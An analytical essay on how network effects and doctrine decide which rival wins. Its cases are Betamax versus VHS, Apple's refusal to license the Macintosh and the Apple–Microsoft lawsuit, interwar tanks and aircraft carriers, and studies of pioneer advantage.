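Suppose one product is worth 10 and its rival is worth 8, and each gains 1 in value for every 100,000 users it has. Newcomers choose the rival once it is more than 200,000 users ahead. If the better product has 300,000 users and the rival has 600,000, a newcomer gets 13 from the better product and 14 from the rival. Each newcomer who chooses the rival widens the gap for the next, a process economists call tipping. If a million people end up with the rival, each gets 18 from it, when each could have had 20 from the better product.

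The worse product needs some early buyers to gain a large enough lead. In Arthur's model, half the buyers prefer each product. If those who prefer the second value it at 10 and the first at 8, they buy the first anyway once it is more than 200,000 users ahead, so the market goes to whichever product first gains such a lead. Arthur compares this to an island where cars all arrive at about the same time and drivers can use either side of the road. A dog running into the road early on might determine which side everyone ends up using.

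Individual buyers would rarely create such a lead by chance. If each is equally likely to choose either product, the gap after 10 million buyers would typically be about 3,000, and it would take an average of 40 billion buyers to reach 200,000. But if television brands each choose for 50,000 customers, the gap would reach 200,000 after an average of 16 choices. Chance therefore matters most when a few large companies decide for many buyers.

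Arthur also assumed that nobody owned either technology or could set its price. An owner whose product falls behind can cut its price. In the example, the better product is worth 1 less than its rival when it is 300,000 users behind, so a discount of slightly more than 1 would keep newcomers buying it. Liebowitz and Margolis make this argument against Arthur in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They point out that the owner of the better product can expect larger profits later, so it can afford to spend more on early customers. Buyers who expect a product to win may also choose it before it takes the lead.

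### Betamax against VHS

Sony launched Betamax in Japan in spring 1975 at about $800, and in the US in February 1976. JVC launched VHS in Japan in October 1976. The most detailed account of their rivalry, *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), is based on company records and Japanese sources.

Sony's patents gave it little protection against JVC. In 1970 Sony, JVC and JVC's much larger parent, Matsushita, had agreed to use each other's video patents and had adopted a shared design for a recorder that sold mainly to schools and businesses. Betamax and VHS both developed from that machine.

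Sony knew that no company could set a worldwide standard by itself, but it handled potential partners badly. It started preparing its factory in autumn 1974, before asking other companies to adopt Betamax, so it couldn't easily change the design to suit them. RCA, a leading American television maker, turned Betamax down because it recorded for only one hour. RCA had tested its own recorder with 200 customers and concluded that they needed at least two hours. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused because it was still improving the machine and was mainly interested in winning over Matsushita. Sony also didn't want to make recorders for other companies to sell under their own names.

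JVC willingly shared VHS with other manufacturers. It supplied finished machines to Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi until they could make their own, and it let partners help improve the design. It asked them to support "the best system we are all working on" rather than VHS itself. By the end of 1976, all three companies and Matsushita backed VHS. By early 1977, Sony had signed up Toshiba, Sanyo and the American brand Zenith for Betamax.

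Matsushita then approached RCA, which wanted a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and increased the recording time from two hours to four in about two months. JVC's staff opposed the change because it made the picture worse. In March 1977 Matsushita agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 machines by the end of the year. General Electric, Magnavox and two other American brands soon joined the VHS group, expecting RCA's choice to win.

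The table uses Cusumano and colleagues' production figures, except that the recording times for 1984 come from Liebowitz and Margolis.

| Year | Beta machines made | VHS machines made | Beta's share | Longest recording, Beta | Longest recording, VHS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 20,000 | 0 | 100% | 1 hour | – |
| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 61% | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 1977 | 424,000 | 339,000 | 56% | 2 hours | 4 hours |
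| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 1979 | 851,000 | 1,336,000 | 39% | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |
| 1980 | 1,489,000 | 2,922,000 | 34% | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |
| 1984 | 6,042,000 | 23,464,000 | 20% | 5 hours | 8 hours |

By 1978 Matsushita could make 100,000 recorders a month, more than all the other Japanese manufacturers combined. Sony could make 45,000. JVC also signed up most of the European brands that weren't committed to a competing design from Philips. By 1983–84, 40 companies sold VHS machines and 12 sold Beta.

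Beta sales grew every year until 1984, when the Beta group made 14 times as many machines as in 1977. Beta's share then fell to 8% in 1985 and 0.3% in 1988, the year Sony started making VHS recorders.

Cusumano and colleagues think that JVC's alliances and Matsushita's factories decided the outcome more than chance did. Their explanation fits the history better than Arthur's random arrivals, although the alliances mattered partly because of the network effects he described. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated the US market and found no number of users beyond which a lead became irreversible, whereas Arthur's theory suggests that Sony couldn't have recovered once VHS was far enough ahead. Sony's countermoves there produced only temporary interruptions.

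### Film rental came later

The larger choice of films on VHS can't explain why Beta lost its lead in 1978, although people often give it as the reason VHS won. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American owners bought no prerecorded tapes. They used their machines mostly to record television programmes, and blank tapes were easy to find for both formats.

Films mattered more in the 1980s, when tape sales and rentals in the US doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. VHS already had more users, so shops stocked more VHS tapes, which gave new buyers another reason to choose VHS. RCA had helped start this cycle in 1978 by giving away two tapes with each recorder. By one 1980 estimate, VHS accounted for 70% to 90% of American tape dealers' revenue. In Britain, companies that rented out televisions also rented out VHS recorders and films.

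Cusumano and colleagues think that VHS would probably have won even without film rental, but that Beta might have survived as a second format. The figures support this, since Beta still had 34% of production in 1980 and lost most of that during the rental boom.

### Was Betamax better?

The case became famous as an example of a worse product winning. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that published Arthur's 1983 paper, describes Beta as "technologically better". Liebowitz and Margolis dispute this. Running a tape more slowly fits a longer programme on it but makes the picture worse. The VHS cassette was larger and held more tape, so a VHS machine could run its tape faster than a Beta machine for the same recording time. Sony had chosen a cassette the size of a paperback because it thought customers would want to carry tapes around.

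They also cite four reviews by the magazine Consumer Reports, which preferred the VHS picture twice and the Beta picture once, and found no difference in the fourth. Cusumano and colleagues think Beta's picture may have been better. In a later book, according to the Independent Institute's summary, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that Beta's picture was technically better but argue that buyers couldn't see the difference on the televisions of the time.

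Recording time did matter to buyers, and the table gives some support for this. Beta's share fell by 16 points in 1978, when VHS machines could record for longer all year. It fell by only one point in 1979, when from March to August Sony's 4.5-hour machine could record for longer than any VHS machine. The evidence is weak because prices and brands were changing too.

Liebowitz and Margolis go further and find no evidence that Sony lost through blunders or by investing too little, which is harder to accept. Sony's president, Akio Morita, later called it a mistake not to have worked harder to build a "family" of companies around Betamax, and Zenith was paying Sony $100 more per machine than RCA paid Matsushita. Liebowitz and Margolis probably also overstate how quickly buyers abandoned Beta, since they put its 1983 world share at 12%, while the production figures give 25%.

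Both explanations are partly right but hard to separate. VHS got its four-hour machine because RCA asked for one and Matsushita was willing to build it. A company with a less demanding partner might have stayed at two hours.

### Why Apple didn't license the Macintosh

The Macintosh had the windows and icons that Xerox's researchers had pioneered, and only Apple could sell it. Microsoft licensed its MS-DOS operating system, and later Windows, to any computer maker that would pay. A customer who wanted Windows could therefore choose among many competing computers, and a software company could reach the users of all of them with one program.

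On 25 June 1985 Microsoft's Bill Gates and Jeff Raikes sent Apple a memo, *Apple Licensing of Mac Technology* (Gates and Raikes, 1985), arguing that no computer company, "not even IBM", could create a standard without independent support. According to the excerpts in Engadget's *Gates wanted to use Mac OS for clones in '85* (2005), businesses considered the Macintosh risky because no other manufacturer made compatible machines, so nobody competed with Apple on price or choice. Gates and Raikes recommended licensing the technology to American and European companies and offered to help, as Macgasm's *Gates urged Apple to make the Macintosh OS a standard* reports.

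Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, and its Macintosh chief, Jean-Louis Gassée, ignored the advice, according to Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history*. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Microsoft's programs made up two-thirds of Macintosh software sales and more Macintoshes would have meant more customers for Microsoft. Microsoft released Windows 1.0 five months later.

Even so, Gates and Raikes were probably right about the market. But Apple made its money selling computers, and licensing would have meant competing with other manufacturers on price, a problem Microsoft did not face because it had no computer business of its own.

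### The 1985 agreement and the lawsuit

In October 1985 Apple told Microsoft that Windows infringed its copyright in the Macintosh's screen displays. The companies settled on 22 November. According to the Northern District of California's decision in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (1989), Apple's first draft would have limited Microsoft to the appearance of the current version of Windows, but Microsoft rejected it. The final text let Microsoft use Windows 1.0's "visual displays" in "present and future software programs".

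Apple gained a five-year right to use any new displays that Microsoft created for Windows. Microsoft also promised to improve Word for the Macintosh and to delay releasing its spreadsheet, Excel, for IBM-compatible computers. Apple owned the better interface but needed Microsoft's programs to sell Macintoshes. This fits Emerson's account of power as dependence and probably explains why Apple accepted such broad terms.

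Windows 1.0 placed windows side by side. Windows 2.0 let them overlap, as they did on the Macintosh, and Apple sued Microsoft in March 1988. A year later, Judge Schwarzer ruled that the companies' licence agreement didn't cover everything in the new version. Apple then listed 189 similarities between its interface and those of Windows 2.03 and Hewlett-Packard's NewWave, a program that ran with Windows. Microsoft answered that 178 of them were already in Windows 1.0. In July 1989 the Northern District of California held that Microsoft had a licence for everything in Windows 2.03 except the overlapping windows and some changes to the icons.

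Apple argued that a court should compare the interfaces as a whole, since users saw the whole screen. The Ninth Circuit's *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp.* (1994) rejected this argument. Microsoft had permission to copy more than 90% of the disputed features in its two later versions of Windows, and copyright didn't protect the rest. Apple could not own the idea of a desktop on a screen, which had come from Xerox. Copyright also gave little protection to obvious icons, such as a page for a document. The court held that Apple could therefore win only if the interfaces were virtually identical, and Apple had not tried to show this.

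The agreement weakened Apple's case, but Apple might have lost even without it. Although Microsoft had no licence for the features that made Windows look more like a Macintosh, the courts found that copyright didn't protect them. Apple might have delayed Windows by suing in 1985, but Microsoft could have responded by supporting the Macintosh less.

### The Macintosh clones

Apple did license the Macintosh system to other computer makers in the mid-1990s. One of them, Power Computing, filed to go public in June 1997, according to The Mac Observer's *June 21*, a calendar of Apple history. Apple ended the licences soon afterwards.

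Licensing so late had an obvious problem. Suppose Apple earned $500 on each computer it sold and $50 on each licence. If a fraction x of the clones replaced one of Apple's own computers, Apple's gain per clone would be:

50 − 500x

Apple would lose money on licensing if more than one clone in ten replaced a sale of its own. Clones were most likely to appeal to people who already owned a Macintosh and its software. Licensing would have had a better chance of adding new users in 1985, before most businesses had chosen Windows.

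By then Microsoft dominated the market. The judge in the US government's antitrust case against the company found in 1999 that it had supplied more than 90% of operating systems for IBM-compatible computers every year for a decade. Its share was well above 80% even with Apple's computers included.

### When licensing pays

A company that licenses its product widely can win the market and still earn little from it. Suppose a company that keeps its design to itself sells 10 of every 100 machines at a profit of $100 each, for a total of $1,000. If it licenses the design, 80 of the 100 machines use it, but the company makes only 20 of those, and competition cuts its profit on each to $40. It also collects a $5 royalty on each of the other 60, so it earns 20 × $40 + 60 × $5 = $1,100. That is only 10% more, even though the design's market share is eight times as large.

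If network effects had cut the closed product's share from 10 machines to 2, the company would have earned only $200 without licensing. Licensing is therefore most attractive when users strongly prefer the most popular product and the owner can't supply the whole market alone. Sony faced both conditions in 1977.

What the licensor keeps for itself matters as much. JVC set the standard but did not dominate the companies that used it. It gave its partners everything they needed to make a complete recorder, and Matsushita soon made more of them than JVC did. In 1984 JVC made 17% of all recorders and Matsushita 25%. A teaching case from NYU Stern concludes that JVC's open sharing of VHS kept it from earning much on its investment.

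Microsoft's licensees could install Windows but couldn't make their own version of it. When computer makers competed on price, more people bought computers, and almost every sale brought Microsoft another fee. IBM, by contrast, had opened its personal computer to imitators without owning the operating system they all needed.

Apple's later success complicates the case for licensing. It became one of the world's most profitable companies without letting other companies sell phones or computers that ran its software, while Google let many manufacturers use Android on their phones. Cult of Mac argues that Apple's profits matter more than its lack of market dominance.

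The network effects may have been weaker by then. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if extra users eventually stop adding much value. A phone with a million apps is probably not much more useful than one with half a million, and people with different phones can still call each other and use the same websites. Apple also let outside developers write apps for the iPhone, so it didn't have to license the phone to gain the independent support that Gates and Raikes had recommended.

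## Rivals with better doctrine: tanks and aircraft carriers between the wars

JVC beat Sony with a technology the two companies had shared from the start. Armed forces can lose a lead in much the same way, and they have no patents to slow a rival down. Britain was first with two of the most important weapons of the Second World War. Its army sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, and its navy put the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, into service in 1918. By 1940 the German army was using tanks much more effectively than the British or the French, and by the end of 1941 the American and Japanese navies had stronger carrier forces than Britain.

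These rivals gained mostly from better doctrine and from the radios, training and freedom to decide that made it usable. If ten tanks without radios drive into range of a hidden gun, most of the crews learn about it only when it hits one of them. With radios, the first crew to spot the gun can warn the rest, and the officer in charge can send half of them round the side. This works only if the crews have practised it and the officer doesn't need permission from a distant headquarters. An enemy who captures a tank doesn't get these complementary assets with it.

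### Britain's tanks, 1916 to 1937

The British army's first tanks were a poor basis for a doctrine. The Mark I weighed 28 tonnes, carried eight men behind armour no more than 12 millimetres thick, and had a top speed of 4.5 kilometres an hour, about walking pace. The army had 49 ready for their first attack, on the Somme on 15 September 1916, and about a third broke down before it started. At Cambrai in November 1917, the army used nearly 400 together on firm ground and broke into the German trenches within hours. But the tanks were too slow and unreliable to keep going, and the Germans won back most of the ground in a counter-attack ten days later. In 1918 it was reasonable to think tanks were for helping infantry across trenches.

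As tanks became faster, Britain was also the first country to test what they could do. On 1 May 1927 the army formed the Experimental Mechanised Force, the first armoured brigade of its kind, and it worked with RAF aircraft. For two years it showed in exercises what mechanised troops could do against ordinary infantry and cavalry. Many officers disliked it, and the army disbanded it in February 1929. In 1925 British engineers had also mounted a field gun on a tank chassis so that artillery could keep up with tanks, but the high command thought this "Birch gun" expensive and unnecessary.

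Britain formed its first permanent armoured division in November 1937, two years after Germany formed three. Percy Hobart, who had led Britain's tank brigade in the mid-1930s, had to retire in 1940 and joined the Home Guard, a part-time volunteer force, as a lance corporal.

Germany built only about 20 tanks in the First World War, and the peace treaty then banned it from having any. According to *The War Hitler Won* (Citino 2011), its officers still had an advantage between the wars because they thought they already had a doctrine that worked, while many other armies were experimenting. Prussia, the state that came to lead Germany, was poor and had stronger neighbours, so from the seventeenth century its rulers tried to fight short wars. Its generals learned to move whole armies around an enemy's flank and surround him. They also let junior commanders act on their own, because an opportunity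 could disappear before orders arrived.

In the 1930s the Germans fitted tanks into this older way of fighting. A panzer division was built around tanks, but its infantry, artillery, reconnaissance troops, supply columns and bridging equipment could all move at the tanks' speed. The British had tried a similar mixture in 1927. The German version probably survived because it matched what German officers already believed about war.

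The German system also had drawbacks, because an army that encourages initiative gets some terrible decisions. Citino describes a Prussian general who launched a frontal assault in 1866 on a dug-in army twice the size of his own.

### More tanks, but fewer radios

In May 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, and the Allies had almost twice as many artillery guns. Germany's one large numerical advantage was in aircraft.

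| | Germany | Allies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divisions | 141 | 135 |
| Tanks | 2,445 | 3,383–4,071 (French only) |
| Artillery guns | 7,378 | 13,974 |
| Aircraft | 5,638 | Under 2,935 |

France's best tanks also had thicker armour than Germany's, and guns that could pierce it.

| Tank | Thickest armour | Main gun | Men in the turret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panzer I (Germany) | 13 mm | Machine guns | 1 |
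| Panzer III (Germany) | 30 mm | 37 mm | 3 |
| Panzer IV (Germany) | 30 mm | 75 mm, short | 3 |
| Renault R35 (France) | About 40 mm | 37 mm, short | 1 |
| SOMUA S35 (France) | 47 mm | 47 mm | 1 |
| Char B1 bis (France) | 60 mm | 47 mm, and 75 mm in the hull | 1 |

Germany has the advantage in the last column. In a three-man turret, one man loads, another aims and fires, and the commander is free to look around and give orders. Armorama's *German Tanks in France 1940*, a review of a book by the tank historian Steven Zaloga, says that French tank commanders had to aim, load and fire the main gun themselves. The review lists the German turret, along with training and tactics, as a reason Germany won with fewer and weaker tanks. But the turret can't have mattered everywhere, because only 337 of the 788 tanks in General Heinz Guderian's corps, which led the German attack, were Panzer IIIs and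 IVs, the models that had it.

German tanks also carried radios, usually at least a receiver, while many French tanks had none. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser shows that this gave the Germans a decisive advantage in mobile fighting, according to *Victory in the West 1940*, a Quarterly Review essay on his book about the campaign. A French platoon leader without a radio had to signal with flags while also working his gun, so it was very hard for French crews to change a plan once the shooting started. A German company could change direction in a few minutes.

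The two armies also grouped their tanks differently. The Germans put almost all of theirs into ten panzer divisions, while the French spread much of theirs among the infantry. According to *The German Armored Army*, a wartime US War Department study, the Germans combined these divisions into corps, and two or more corps into an armoured group that could act almost as an army of its own. A New York Journal of Books review of Lloyd Clark's history *Blitzkrieg* suggests that France could have disrupted or even stopped the German advance on several occasions if it had grouped its tanks in the German way.

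The French did have three light mechanised divisions and three heavier armoured ones when the German attack began, and they were forming a fourth armoured division. But the first of the heavier divisions was only a few months old, and French commanders mostly sent these divisions into battle separately. The fourth, under Charles de Gaulle, attacked at Montcornet on 17 May with over 200 tanks and drove the Germans back, but it had to retreat because it had too little support and came under German air attack.

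French doctrine worked when the battle went as French commanders had planned. They expected to hold a prepared line with heavy artillery and move forward in careful stages. At Gembloux in Belgium, on 14 and 15 May, French troops with about 400 tanks fought this way and stopped a German force with about 600.

### How the Germans broke through at Sedan

The German plan took advantage of Allied expectations. One group of German armies attacked the Netherlands and Belgium, and the best French and British troops moved north to meet it. A second group, with most of the panzer divisions, drove through the wooded hills of the Ardennes to the river Meuse at Sedan. French planners thought this would take the Germans two weeks. A French general who tested the idea in exercises in 1938 had estimated 60 hours, and the Germans took 57.

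The breakthrough went roughly as follows:

1. **Concentration.** France had at least 1.4 tanks for every German one overall. At Sedan, Guderian had 771 tanks and the French about 300, a German advantage of about 2.6 to 1. Few of the French tanks were close to the river when the attack began.
2. **Bombing.** Guderian had only 141 guns to the defenders' 174 and little ammunition, so he relied on aircraft. They attacked in small groups for eight hours on 13 May. They didn't destroy a single bunker with a direct hit, and French casualties came to just 56. But the bombs cut the telephone cables, most of which lay in the open, and many French gunners had left their positions before the ground attack began.
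3. **Crossing.** Infantry and engineers crossed in rubber boats. French artillery destroyed 81 of the 96 boats gathered for one division, whose crossing succeeded only because 11 men knocked out seven bunkers on their own initiative.
4. **Helping the neighbours.** The division in the centre got across first. Its troops then turned sideways and silenced the guns that were holding up the division to their west.
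5. **Panic.** At about 7 p.m. a false report spread that German tanks were already across, and many soldiers of the French 55th Division, mostly reservists over 30, abandoned their positions.
6. **Exploitation.** German engineers finished a pontoon bridge in the night, and the first tanks crossed at 7.20 the next morning. The British sent 71 bombers to destroy the bridges and lost at least 40. French counter-attacks over the next few days came late and in confusion. Guderian turned west, and on 20 May his tanks reached the Channel, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

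The German tanks did little of the fighting at the river crossing at Sedan. Infantry, engineers and aircraft opened the gap, which mattered because the tanks could move through it faster than the French could send reserves. The French would probably still have lost there with another thousand tanks, unless they could also have got them there in time.

### Was it doctrine or luck?

In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the official German history of the campaign, Frieser (1995) argues that people have read too much planning into Germany's victory over France. In his account, both armies had solid systems and sound plans, and the outcome, which was not certain, depended on how well each side carried out its plans, and improvised, in the confusion of battle. He also rejects the idea that Germany entered the war with a theory of "blitzkrieg", or lightning war. Citino agrees that the German army hardly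 used the word, which American magazines made popular.

Many events at Sedan support Frieser:

- Guderian's superior, Ewald von Kleist, wanted a single large air attack instead of continuous raids. His wishes reached the air force through an official order, and its commander on the spot said that this had arrived too late to change anything.
- Kleist also told Guderian to cross further west, and Guderian ignored him.
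- The columns in the Ardennes produced about 250 kilometres of traffic jams, which made a target that Allied aircraft mostly missed.
- Guderian broke out of Sedan against the instructions of Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff.

The preface to Frieser's second edition calls Hitler's strategy a mixture of gambling, coincidence, opportunism and the initiative of tank commanders.

Quarterly Review quotes that preface and rejects it. Because the essay is polemical and admires Hitler's planning, much of it deserves little weight, but it makes one good point. The results weren't pure luck, even if nobody could predict them, because the Germans chose to put radios in their tanks and to train officers to use their judgement. Guderian's disobedience was a product of the system. It would also be odd for a long run of coincidences to favour only one side.

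Suppose a German victory needed six uncertain things to go right. With even odds on each, all six would happen about once in 64 attempts. If better training and quicker decisions raised the odds on each to 85%, all six would happen more than a third of the time (0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38). On these made-up numbers, doctrine makes victory about 24 times as likely, but the attack still fails more often than not. I think something like this is the best way to reconcile the two views. Frieser's account seems compatible with it, since Citino reads the book as moving the explanation from equipment to doctrine, planning and command. According to HistoryNet's review of Clark's book, he also credits updated German methods, not only tanks and dive-bombers.

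Germany's wider record also makes luck alone a less convincing explanation. Citino points out that the Germans won their first encounter with every army they met, including the American one in Tunisia. Several of those armies were small, so some of these wins prove little, but the French and Soviet armies were large. Germany still lost the war. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain survived long enough to learn the same methods, and they had much more industry.

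### The Royal Navy loses its aircraft

Britain's lead in naval aviation in 1918 was larger than its lead in tanks. The Royal Navy had the first torpedo planes, and in July 1918 seven fighters from HMS Furious, an earlier carrier without a full-length deck, destroyed two Zeppelins in their shed at Tondern. In 1921 a British mission went to Japan to train Japanese naval pilots, which helped a future enemy catch up.

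On 1 April 1918, after German air raids on London, the British government merged the army's and navy's air services into the Royal Air Force. The RAF now controlled the navy's aircraft, but its priority was long-range bombing. In 1937 the government decided to return the Fleet Air Arm, the RAF branch that flew from ships, to the navy. It completed the transfer in May 1939, four months before the war.

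This mattered partly because of aircraft design. Lockhart (2018), in *Naval Aviation Development in World War II*, an article on a US Navy history website, describes how the Americans worked with companies such as Grumman to develop aircraft specially for carriers. The Royal Navy often had to adapt land-based ones. The Seafire, a naval version of the Spitfire, had short range and a narrow undercarriage, and often crashed on landing. The navy also insisted on a second crewman, a navigator, in many of its fighters, which made them slower. Lockhart is a retired US Marine writing for the US Navy, so his praise for American methods isn't surprising, but the Royal Navy's choices support it, since most of the aircraft on its carriers in the Pacific were American by the end of the war.

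RAF control can't explain everything, however. Naval officers required a navigator on board so that aircraft could find their way over open sea. This solved a real problem but made British fighters less effective in combat.

### Faster landings and bigger air groups

The US Navy kept control of its aircraft. Congress considered about 17 bills to merge military aviation into a single service, as Britain had done, but none passed, and in 1921 the navy got its own Bureau of Aeronautics under Admiral William Moffett. In the 1929 Fleet Problem, one of the navy's large yearly exercises, Admiral Joseph Reeves sent the carrier Saratoga on a fast night run to launch a mock air attack on the Panama Canal. His maneuver was an early version of the independent carrier force that the navy used in the Pacific 13 years later.

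The biggest practical improvement was in how crews handled aircraft on deck. At first, each plane that landed had to be out of the way before the next could come in. American crews on the Langley, the navy's first carrier, began using a barrier of cables across the deck. They lowered it to let a plane that had landed taxi forward, then raised it to protect the parked aircraft from the next landing. Naval Gazing (2025), a blog on naval history, reports that this cut the time per landing from three and a half minutes to 90 seconds or less. The Americans accepted that a plane that hit the barrier usually damaged its propeller.

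Recovering 30 aircraft takes a carrier 45 minutes instead of 105. The last pilot to land therefore needs one hour less fuel for waiting. At a cruising speed of 120 knots, he could use that hour to attack a target 60 nautical miles farther away.

The barrier also let crews park aircraft on deck, so a carrier could take more than its hangar held. British crews usually stored their aircraft below, a habit from the previous decade, when aircraft were more fragile, so the size of the hangar limited the size of a British air group.

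| Navy | Carriers in September 1939 | Example of a new carrier | Aircraft carried, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 7 | HMS Illustrious (1940) | 36 |
| Japan | 6 | Shōkaku (1941) | 72 |
| United States | 5 | USS Enterprise (1938) | 80 |

Britain started the war with the most carriers but not the most carrier aircraft. Illustrious carried fewer aircraft partly because its designers gave up hangar space for armour. HMS Ark Royal, completed in 1938 without an armoured hangar, carried about 60. Lockhart notes that armoured decks later protected British carriers well against bombs in the Mediterranean and Japanese suicide aircraft in the Pacific.

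The two navies also treated risk differently. According to Naval Gazing (2024), American carrier captains needed an aviation qualification, while British captains usually had to take their pilots' word for what was possible. British pilots who thought a captain was rushing them could complain to their own superiors. The Americans pushed for faster landings and longer flights and expected to lose some aircraft, which was probably easier for a navy that could count on replacements.

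### Carriers in battle, 1940 to 1942

Carriers had already proved useful to the British. In November 1940, 21 slow biplanes from Illustrious disabled three Italian battleships in the harbour at Taranto. Neither Germany nor Italy had a working carrier, so the Royal Navy could achieve a good deal in European waters with small air groups.

Japan's contribution was to mass its large carriers, which it grouped into one fleet in April 1941. On 7 December, about 350 aircraft from six of them attacked the American base at Pearl Harbor and sank or damaged all eight battleships there. The following April, five Japanese carriers entered the Indian Ocean. The British had three there, but with only about a third as many aircraft, and their commander avoided a daylight battle. The Japanese sank the old carrier Hermes and two cruisers.

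The Japanese advantage lasted six months. At Midway in June 1942, three American carriers with about 230 aircraft met four Japanese carriers with about 250. Better deck handling let the Americans carry an average of 78 aircraft per ship against 62, which nearly made up for having one fewer carrier, and more than 100 aircraft based on Midway itself gave them the larger total. Their codebreakers had worked out the Japanese plan, and by luck their dive-bombers arrived while the Japanese fighters were busy with a low-level attack. Three of the Japanese carriers were on fire within minutes. The Americans sank all four and lost one of their own.

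American naval doctrine was still unsettled in 1941. Many senior admirals saw battleships as the main weapon, and the attack on Pearl Harbor left them with few battleships to use. The navy's three Pacific carriers were away from the harbour that day. Historians disagree over whether the navy had sensibly kept both options open or had been slow to change.

Britain continued to invent after the Second World War. Hone and Friedman, in *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*, credit the Royal Navy with three innovations that made the modern jet carrier possible: the angled deck, the steam catapult and an optical landing aid. The US Navy, which by then had far more carriers, quickly adopted all three.

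Britain lost the carrier lead mainly to an ally, the United States, which made the loss less dangerous but still changed who could set terms. In 1945 the Royal Navy's largest fleet of the war operated off Okinawa as one task force within the American fleet, and most of its aircraft were American. In Emerson's terms, Britain now depended on the United States for something it couldn't easily get elsewhere.

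### Four explanations of military innovation

Political scientists have used these cases to argue about why some armed forces change and others don't. *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (Posen, 2014; first published in 1984) compares France, Britain and Germany between the wars. Barry Posen assumes that large organisations avoid changes that upset their routines and careers, and argues that civilian leaders force change when a foreign threat becomes serious. A survey of the field in *Small Wars Journal* therefore classes his theory as innovation from the top down.

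Some of the timing fits Posen's theory. Britain returned the navy's aircraft to it as the German and Japanese threats grew, and Hitler overruled Halder's initial doubts about attacking through the Ardennes. But Citino traces the German preference for fast, mobile war to long before Hitler. Civilian intervention doesn't always help, either, since civilians caused much of the damage to British naval aviation by creating the RAF. The Americans did better partly because their civilian leaders left the navy in control of its aircraft.

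In *Winning the Next War*, Stephen Peter Rosen (1991) places the main cause of peacetime innovation inside the services. He argues that it needs respected senior officers who see that war is changing, work out a new way to win and create a path to promotion for officers who specialise in it. Without that path, young officers have little reason to join the new branch, because doing so would end their careers.

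The best evidence for this is the 1926 law on American carrier captains, which meant that ambitious officers had to learn about flying. Ernest King, who commanded the US Navy in the war, qualified as a pilot at 48, and William Halsey, another famous admiral, at 52. Hobart's treatment in Britain shows the opposite. But American aviators could not count on promotion. Eugene Wilson, Reeves's chief of staff, left the navy because he thought the Panama exercise had ruined his career. Rosen's theory also doesn't explain why one navy had a leader like Moffett and another didn't.

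Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) explains doctrine through organisational culture, meaning what officers take for granted about soldiers and war. In 1928 French politicians, many of whom distrusted a professional army, cut military service to one year. French officers believed that one-year conscripts couldn't carry out fast, complicated attacks, so they chose a slow, defensive doctrine. Officers with different beliefs might have chosen a different doctrine for the same conscripts. Kier's theory fits France well and explains why a wealthy country with excellent tanks planned to use them so cautiously. But the theory is hard to test, because a historian can usually find a belief that matches what an army did.

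According to a review from Air University Press, Michael Horowitz argues that a country's ability to adopt an existing innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the organisation has to change. Expensive innovations favour rich countries. Those that demand a lot of reorganisation can handicap the strongest countries, which have more units, careers and habits to protect.

Carriers needed both money and reorganisation, and only Britain, Japan and the United States had large carrier forces in 1941. Horowitz's theory may also explain why Germany overtook Britain and France in tanks. The Treaty of Versailles had left Germany with a small army and no tank units, so it had fewer established units to defend. The theory is less useful for explaining the difference between Britain and the United States, since both could afford carriers. They differed in who controlled the aircraft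 and who commanded the ships, which Rosen's theory addresses more directly.

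## How often inventors keep the gains

EMI, Xerox, Kodak, Sony and the Royal Navy all lost a lead, but a list of losers isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. To do that, researchers have to choose the inventions before they look up the results. Those who have tried usually find that inventors keep a small part of what their inventions are worth, though an inventor can keep a small part and still lead the market.

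### What the famous cases leave out

Suppose 100 companies each have an important invention to themselves, and 80 of them keep their markets. If writers write about half the losers but only a tenth of the winners, readers will hear about ten failures and eight successes, and will conclude that most inventors lose.

Writers also prefer companies that readers know, such as Kodak and Xerox, because their mistakes make good stories. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter by Lieberman and Montgomery, mentions a company few people remember, Docutel, which sold the original automatic teller machines and lost its place when banks needed electronic funds transfer.

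Hindsight adds another bias, because lists of missed opportunities leave out the inventions that companies were right to drop. Kodak's 1975 digital camera looks like a great missed opportunity because digital cameras later sold in the millions. If nobody had wanted them, the prototype would be forgotten along with hundreds of others, and dropping it would look sensible.

Researchers can overestimate the advantage of being first by studying only survivors. In 1983 the trade magazine Advertising Age reported that 19 of the 25 brands that led their markets in 1923 still did. Marketing writers took this as evidence that being first is an advantage, but the list started with brands that already led, and most of them hadn't been first. Much of the other evidence came from a large business database in which 52% of firms called themselves pioneers, but it left out pioneers that had gone out of business.

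### Companies that sold first

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to avoid both problems by using sources written when each product was new. They used 450 articles and 125 books to find the first company to sell in each of 50 product categories. Old sources can point to a different pioneer than people would name today. In the 1960s, for example, a financial magazine called Howard Johnson's the pioneer of restaurant franchising, a description many people would now give to McDonald's.

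They had enough information to calculate results for 36 categories. They had chosen seven of these because each had a famous supposed pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid. The column for the other 29 is calculated from their figures. An "early leader" is the company with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

| | All 36 pioneers | 7 in famous categories | Other 29 | Early leaders |
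| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped selling under the original brand | 47% | 29% | 52% | 8% |
| Average market share in 1990 | 10% | 21% | 8% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 29% | 7% | 53% |

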